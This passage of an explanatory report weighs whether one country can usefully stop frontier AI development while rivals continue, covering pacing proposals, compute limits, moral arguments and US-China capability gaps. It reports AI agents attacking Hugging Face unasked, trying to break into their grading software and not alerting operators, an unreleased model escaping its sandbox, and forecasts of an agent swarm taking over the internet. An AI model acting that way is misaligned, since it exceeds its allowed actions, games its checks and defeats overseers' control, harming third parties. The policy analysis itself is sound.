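# Can AI development be stopped while China, Russia and North Korea continue it?

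## What is being developed, by whom, and what stopping would mean

Companies in the United States and China are developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that some of their own makers regard as dangerous. Since at least 2023, people have disagreed about whether one country should stop this work while others continue. Some argue that a country that stops gains nothing because its rivals, usually named as China, Russia and North Korea, will carry on. Others reply that there is a third option. Governments let scientists work on dangerous pathogens in approved laboratories under strict safeguards, and could treat dangerous AI research the same way. The strength of each argument depends on what the developers are building and exactly which work would stop.

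### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that a single system can write software, answer medical questions, work through a mathematical proof and operate a computer. Because newer models are more capable, a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer is.

To make one, a developer needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. It also needs data, including text, images, program code and, increasingly, practice tasks with answers that a computer can check. It needs research methods, meaning model designs and training procedures, which determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Finally, it needs staff who can keep all this running at a scale that few people have handled.

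Training begins with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later ones. In post-training, developers shape the model for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the software rewards success. Gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, according to the second International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the field, in a passage that appears in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026).

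The finished product is a file of weights, the model's internal numbers, which are fixed by training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the experiments and failed runs, though they still need chips to run it. Companies therefore guard their weights. When Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, postponed the pre-training of its next model in November 2026, it gave better protection of weights as one of its reasons, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

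Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anybody may download, run and retrain. The developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers and never hold the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the report's later edition.

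A developer that is behind can also narrow the gap without having a stronger model's weights. In a process called distillation, it asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect but costs much less than the original research.

### Where development stands in December 2026

American companies make the strongest models, chiefly Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies are some months behind. The leading companies hold back their best models, so the ones on sale are a poor guide to the state of the art. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult,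 if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

A country that stopped new development but kept using its existing models would still have the unreleased models inside its companies. Outsiders who compare American and Chinese models on public tests see only the models each side has chosen to release.

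### Two dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. In deliberate misuse, the system does what its users want, but the users are a hostile state or group that wants, for example, to attack computer networks or build a biological weapon. A system out of control could harm everyone regardless of who built it, and Americans would be no safer if it were American rather than Chinese. The danger of misuse depends almost entirely on who holds the system. The strength of an argument about rivals can therefore depend on which danger it addresses.

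In a 2026 example of loss of control, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the software that was grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. This is one executive's forecast, and the incident itself shows only that agents of this kind can pursue a goal far outside their instructions.

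OpenAI's leaders go further in one respect, arguing that even a system that fully shares its developers' aims could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

The deepest disagreement in the debate is about how likely loss of control is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard it as the default result of building AI that far surpasses people, and expect it to end in human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a worldwide halt. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. Someone who agrees with Barnett and Scher, unlike someone who agrees with Amodei, will accept a large loss of national power to avoid losing control of AI.

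### AI that helps to build AI

The dispute grew urgent in 2026 because AI began to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The industry has not reached that point. The Japanese trade site @IT described three stages on the way in *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026). In the first, AI writes code and analyses results while people set the goals and approve each change. In the second, it runs whole cycles of experiments on a question people have set; in one trial, nine copies of Claude did so for five days. In the third, it also judges the results, chooses the direction of research and produces the improved system that repeats the process.

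By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The amount of code is a weak measure of progress, since more code need not mean better models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI but found that human researchers still direct the work. Staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews and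 deserves less weight than the benchmark scores.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers.

If today's best models speed up work on the next ones, there is less time for safety research on each generation. A developer that is ahead may also pull further ahead, which increases both the disadvantage of stopping and the danger of continuing. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). OpenAI paused its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped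 from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Amodei published his essay in September. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He wrote that by 2026 models had become a "gold mine of insight".

### Four things that people call stopping

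The plain meaning of stopping AI development is ending work on models more capable than today's while existing models stay in use. The proposals that supporters or critics call a stop differ in how long the restriction would last and how much it would cover.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Lifting such a ban would require a new law, even if safety research progressed.

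Barnett and Scher want a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without risking catastrophe. They concede that this could take decades. Their proposal goes beyond the ordinary meaning of stopping AI development because it also restricts deployment. They want governments to build the legal and technical means for a halt in advance, so that the world could halt on demand.

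Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up while training continues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggested that legislation set this wait at about 60 to 90 days.

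The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), found the offer absurdly small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After reading the details, he revised the 50 to 85. Some arithmetic supports him on the voluntary rule. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to twelve weeks, whereas Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between twelve and eighteen months, which is near his target. Even that total assumes that each generation depends on the one before and that research with older models makes no progress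 during the waits.

Lawmakers could ban only certain kinds of research, such as full recursive self-improvement or the use of AI to help design biological weapons, and let companies continue training larger models for other purposes. Those who accept such a ban would give up less than under a broader one, but its value depends on whether inspectors can distinguish the banned research from similar work that is allowed.

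### Alone, on condition, or together

States can adopt any of these measures on different terms. Under unilateral restraint, one state stops or slows development regardless of what its rivals do. Under conditional restraint, it does so only if named rivals do the same, so it gives up little until they accept. Under joint restraint, several states stop or slow together, usually under an agreement with some way to check compliance.

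Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. The Indian Express reported that, in the meantime, he wants tighter limits on chip exports and on unauthorised distillation. Yet Anthropic postponed its own training without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI also paused unilaterally. OpenAI said that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, which is why it now wants common ones. The two cases show that a leading company can hold back alone for a short time, but they are weak evidence about a state, which would have to do so for years.

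### A halt on large training runs, worked through

Suppose that a government forbids any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a round number chosen for illustration. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a pre-training run at six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the model reads:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the developer would have to cancel the run. With half as many weights, the run would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations and would be allowed.

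What ceases, then, is the pre-training of the largest new models. A good deal continues:

- Companies go on using and selling every model they have, and the unreleased ones go on writing code and running experiments.
- Post-training of existing models continues, unless the law counts those operations too.
- Developers distil large existing models into smaller ones that fall below the line.
- Researchers look for methods that draw more capability from each operation, so that a permitted run in a later year may match a forbidden run of today.

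Capability would keep rising by these routes, probably more slowly. In METR's work at Anthropic, the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration, which gives some idea of how important these routes are. That finding covers only the acceleration, so larger runs may still supply much of the underlying progress, and a halt would remove that part. To stop development fully, a government would also have to restrict research methods and guard weights against theft. Barnett and Scher treat both as open problems separate from chip control.

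OpenAI has proposed drawing the line by capability instead. It prefers to measure this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom noted. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures the company has published. Compute is easier to inspect because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity in one place, but under a fixed compute limit, models can still become more capable as methods improve.

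## The argument that stopping alone is futile

An American law limiting the size of training runs would bind American companies and few others, so a laboratory in Beijing could keep training above the limit. Many people conclude that a country stopping alone would give up its lead and get nothing in return.

### Four premises and a hidden one

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

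1. Rivals can reach dangerous capability without the state that stops.
2. They will choose to.
3. The result is as bad, or worse, when they do it.
4. The state that stops cannot prevent them.

If all four hold, the dangerous system arrives anyway, and the state that stopped has also lost its lead.

The argument holds only if every premise is true. The first premise is doubtful if Chinese laboratories make progress largely by copying American models, and the second is doubtful if China's leaders fear loss of control as much as some Americans do. The third fails if the rival is more careful, and the fourth fails if control over the supply of chips lets one state hold another back.

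Saying that stopping achieves nothing also takes more confidence than most people have. Suppose someone is 90% sure that rivals can build the system, 90% sure that they would choose to if they could, and 90% sure that nobody could then prevent them. The chance that a rival builds it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the danger is the same whoever builds the system, stopping removes about a quarter of it. The numbers are invented, but small doubts about each premise add up whatever the figures. A defender can claim instead that stopping achieves too little to outweigh its drawbacks. That is more plausible, but it requires an estimate of those drawbacks.

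The premises also don't account for delay. If the leader stops and a rival reaches the same point three years later than the leader would have, safety researchers gain three years. How much that helps depends on what they can do in that time.

The argument also rests on an unstated premise that a state must either stop or race. A state could instead slow down while keeping some of its lead, offer to stop if others do, or allow dangerous research only in approved laboratories under safeguards. The American government has looked beyond the two options. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that it was willing to discuss common dangers with Beijing. Even if stopping were useless, racing would need its own defence, because the leading state's progress may add to the danger.

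### Futility and disadvantage

The argument conflates two claims, either of which can be true when the other is false. The futility claim is that one state's restraint does not reduce the danger, because others will create it anyway. The disadvantage claim is that one state's restraint gives power to its rivals.

Suppose nobody can control an AI system beyond a certain level of capability. The United States stops, China builds such a system, and the system escapes and ruins both countries. American restraint is futile in this case, but it gives China no advantage, because China never controls the system.

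Suppose one American and one Chinese project each carry a 10% risk of a worldwide catastrophe, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the United States stops, the chance falls to 10%. China gains whatever power the technology provides, so the disadvantage claim is true, but the American decision to stop has still cut the danger almost in half. The result would change if the Chinese project became more or less careful once it had no competitor.

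In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. ("Alignment" means making an AI system's aims match those of its developers.) Even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, he continues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard finds it contradictory to claim that the same systems might escape human control in America but would remain obedient to the state in China. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's "even if" presents loss of control and military domination as separate possibilities. His confidence that American companies are preventing the risks is the weaker part of his argument, since the swarm that alarmed him was American.

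The disadvantage claim can also be wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that if compute or automated research were limited, American laboratories would lose a chunk of their lead but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese laboratories would have less new American work to learn from. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, based on an American advantage in compute of about nine to one. Both are about slowing down, however, and a complete stop would eliminate any lead if it lasted long enough.

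### Who makes the argument

American politicians made this argument in September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. A week later he told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, which paraphrases the remark from Reuters. Both men argued that stopping would put the United States at a disadvantage, but neither argued that an American halt would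 leave the risk of losing control of AI unchanged.

President Donald Trump put it more briefly: "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). He called efforts to slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also wrote that Xi Jinping had said China would do nothing to limit AI, and that talk of AI taking over the world was a hoax, according to Ynet's report on his posts (2026). The remark about Xi supports the second premise, though only on Trump's word. But if Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, he cannot also argue that rivals will create it anyway, which leaves him only the disadvantage claim.

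In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then be enslaved to Chinese AI.

Michael Barrett, a Canadian member of Parliament, came closer to the futility claim. He asked committee witnesses what would happen if Canada restricted AI development under treaties that Russia or China refused to join. In that case, he said, their work would proceed "while we just watch and hope that things don't get out of hand", according to openparliament.ca. He also asked whether Canada could use AI models to defend itself against those of rogue states. The futility claim is much stronger for Canada than for the United States, because a Canadian halt would stop very little of the world's frontier research.

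None of these statements mentions North Korea, but the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites it as a state that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to deter. The article concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work" and that a pause is already too late, since Chinese hackers have used an openly available model to attack Taiwanese government websites. That is good evidence that nobody can withdraw today's hacking tools. It is less relevant to a halt on more capable models, which nobody has released yet. Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) objects even to slowing down.

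Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian states could use for conquest. He added that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because in a close race each side abandons caution for fear of the other. On this view, a lead is valuable partly because its holder can use some of that time to work on safety.

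### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei accepts both the danger and the problem of rivals, and he has tried to devise a policy that addresses both. In his September essay, he argues for slowing down because AI plays a growing part in its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He treats the attack as a warning to the whole industry, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. Ynet reports that some 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that not one alerted its operators.

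Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
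- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

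Laboratories would use the time gained by slowing down to improve day-to-day operations, alignment and testing, and to study what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, since beyond that the Chinese projects would pull ahead. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that he told CBS the "hardest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

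American laboratories that slow down alone can delay their work by no more than their lead before Chinese laboratories catch up. If the lead is 12 months and American laboratories work at half speed while Chinese ones do not slow at all, the lead is gone after two years. By then American work is 12 months behind where it would have been at full speed. A gentler slowdown would last longer but delay the work by the same 12 months in total. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, and he hopes for an extra year or two. The lead alone would give him, at best, the lower end of what he wants. This calculation holds only if Chinese laboratories would keep their speed without new American models to learn from, which ChinaTalk disputes.

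This is why Amodei, who wants to slow down, also wants a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes from the essay. Besides limiting chip exports, he would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. Anthropic has argued that acting against distillation and the evasion of export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is about the delay Amodei is asking for. But according to Kumari, he expects his measures to widen the lead over three to five years, while he fears a swarm capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months. American companies would therefore have to do much of their slowing before the larger lead existed.

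The measures may also hinder the third step, which needs China's cooperation. Chinese state media called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic expects a larger lead to help it engage Chinese experts on safety, but Beijing is at least as likely to see an offer of cooperation as part of the same campaign when it comes from a government that is restricting China's chip supply.

### Anthropic's delay

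Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 gives two reasons against stopping besides the fear that authoritarian states will build AI first: AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Neither concerns rivals, so he would presumably oppose a halt even if China agreed to join. Amodei adds, about the belief that AI can be built safely, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise makes little sense for someone who thinks stopping alone is futile, since Chinese companies would presumably carry on whatever Anthropic believed.

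The essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The pacing rule would block developers from training or deploying models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

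Anthropic also acted before any law required it to. It has postponed its next pre-training by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with security and alignment by January. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

The six-week delay is a real but small example of unilateral restraint, and outsiders can verify little of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original date and that Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. This made the announcement less newsworthy, but the claim is more credible because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors showed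 no sign of regarding the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless.

Rivals carried on, and the closest of them were American. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic has had more support on embedded evaluators. According to Amodei, the White House has since advocated similar steps across the industry, though he does not show that Anthropic's example was the cause. If it was, one developer's restraint changed what others were asked to do, an effect the futility argument leaves out.

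In Amodei's general theory of such influence, the "race to the top", a company that adopts a good practice attracts talented staff and so pushes competitors to copy it. He admits that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race for capability as well as safety. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can set an example, so the theory does not by itself justify staying in front.

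### Does anyone want to stop alone?

Campaigners for a pause often complain that critics respond to a proposal the campaigners never made. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, dramatizes this complaint. A supporter proposes talks with China on a pause that each side could verify, and the opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally. The supporter suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse, or might sign and then cheat, but the opponent keeps returning to the unilateral pause.

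Campaigners' statements largely support Alexander's claim. PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that the goal is not for a country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". They want enough major powers to declare that they are willing to halt so that none of them loses by agreeing. The AI researcher David Krueger describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world, with each early step conditional on the others.

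But in its proposal to pause training of the most powerful systems, PauseAI also says that individual countries can and should act right now. This need not contradict its call for a treaty, since the word "primarily" allows for other measures. A country might practice conditional restraint by passing a law that takes effect once others pass theirs. A country with no frontier developer would give up almost nothing by banning frontier training, though the ban would have almost no direct effect. But if the United States followed the advice immediately and without conditions, it would be stopping alone, and the futility argument would fully apply.

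Alexander challenges critics to name anyone who wants the United States to stop alone. The best candidates are American legislators. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Sanders has demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development, and he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill to ban building more AI computing power in the United States. The bill also covers related exports, so it would put some pressure on other countries, but it would not depend on their consent. The permanent ban on superintelligent AI that Sanders and Casar propose would also bind only the United States. ChinaTalk argues that America could regulate without an agreement with China, although it is discussing a slowdown rather than a stop.

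The futility argument therefore applies to some proposals in Congress, but not to the treaty that the best-known campaigners mainly propose. Against a treaty, the argument needs a different second premise, that rivals would not sign or would not comply. A rival's conduct when nobody has offered it a deal is poor evidence for either claim.

### "If I do not, someone else will"

Individuals use the same reasoning about their own work. An engineer at an AI company may believe that the company is doing something dangerous, but that another engineer would replace her within a month if she quit. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons.

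Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. Each bandit has plainly harmed someone. The next week, feeling uneasy, they each take a single bean from every villager's bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one, so each bandit can say that he has made no difference to anyone. Yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a person who contributes an imperceptible part of a harm is answerable for that fraction of it. An engineer who contributes a thousandth of a dangerous system therefore cannot excuse herself by saying that her share is small.

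Replacement is a harder case, because someone else would have done everything she did. A person who judges acts by their results must then look at side effects. One refusal may encourage others, and the person who refuses can spend her time on something better. Bernard Williams described such a case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams objected that a theory that only weighs results leaves out George's integrity, his relation to the projects on which he has built his life. The case for founding Anthropic resembles the argument for taking the job. Amodei writes that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

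Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) takes the problem further with a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If the United States and China each built a dangerous system because it expected the other to, neither could escape blame by saying that the other would have done so anyway. This shows that the excuse fails as a moral defence, but it does not show that stopping alone would save anyone.

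Julia Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) offers a way to connect blame with usefulness. Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if it does not change whether the result occurs, as long as the result might otherwise fail for lack of such acts. One state's restraint could help in this sense while a joint halt was still possible but not assured. It could not help if the other powers were certain to refuse whatever anyone did.

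The excuse is also weaker for states than for job applicants. When George turns down the post, the laboratory hires another chemist and has as many as before. But China's laboratories are already at work, so if the United States stopped, there would be one fewer country at the frontier, as in the example of two projects with a 10% risk each. Researchers and investors might move abroad and fill part of the gap, but they could not take the American data centres with them.

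## Could rivals continue without the country that stops?

China could continue without the United States, though probably more slowly than it does now. As far as outsiders know, Russia and North Korea have neither the chips nor the staff to build a frontier model, but both can use models others have built. The first premise of the futility argument, that rivals can reach dangerous capability without the state that stops, is therefore much stronger for China than for the other two. Even for China, the premise does not specify how long that would take.

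### How far behind China is

The usual measure is the raw lead, meaning how many months earlier the leader reached the follower's present capability. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scored 145.3 on the index in September 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed about five months earlier. Such estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which spans nearly a year of progress at the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year since late 2024, as estimated by Epoch AI.

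In May, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind. Amodei's range of six to 12 months covers both figures. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in the same range until July, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. That model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

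Other estimates of the gap are also low. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months. It also cites a ranking of the most-used models, though usage reflects price as well as ability. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% difference in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

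A gap of a few per cent in test scores can mean a long delay when the leading models all score near the top of the scale. Bloomberg's 3% is the gap between 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, yet only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 answered 90% of a set of hard science questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96%. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4.

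Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was only about two months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier at designing web pages, but a week after its release the British and American testing bodies reported much weaker results at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that the model completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

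A given gap in ability also represents fewer months when the frontier moves faster. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months since January 2026, with an average gap of eight index points. At 14 points a year, closing that gap would take almost seven months. A four-month lag fits if the frontier has lately moved nearly twice as fast, which is about the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. The lag can therefore shrink because the Americans have sped up, even if the Chinese have come no closer in ability.

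All these comparisons date models by public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, because Chinese laboratories tend to hold models back less. The gap also changes abruptly with each release, and may soon grow to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The best-supported figure is seven or eight months for released models tested on a broad range of tasks, while the claims of near parity rest on narrower evidence.

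### Chips, electricity and staff

China's main shortage is chips. By Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, China has a tenth of the combined American and Chinese compute, and so less than a tenth of the world's. The gap between leading laboratories is larger. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

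Domestic production is unlikely to close this gap soon. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Huawei's share could fall even if its output rises, because Nvidia is growing quickly. Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the figure, but an IFP projection quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also shows a large gap. In that projection, the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. Smuggled chips would then supply about two-thirds of China's new compute.

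China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that spare power is of little use without advanced chips and memory. Cheap electricity does help China run less efficient chips. Staff are a smaller constraint, though Chinese laboratories have small teams. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

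### Russia and North Korea

JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race", and neither Russia nor North Korea has shown a model near the frontier. Russia's main developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes GigaChat, and the technology company Yandex, which makes YandexGPT. Yandex's Chervonenkis, the most powerful Russian machine in recent public supercomputer rankings, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would need about 19 years of continuous running to train a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Russia may have chips it does not advertise, but Western sanctions since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine have made large purchases difficult. About 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, also left Russia in 2022, according to its digital minister.

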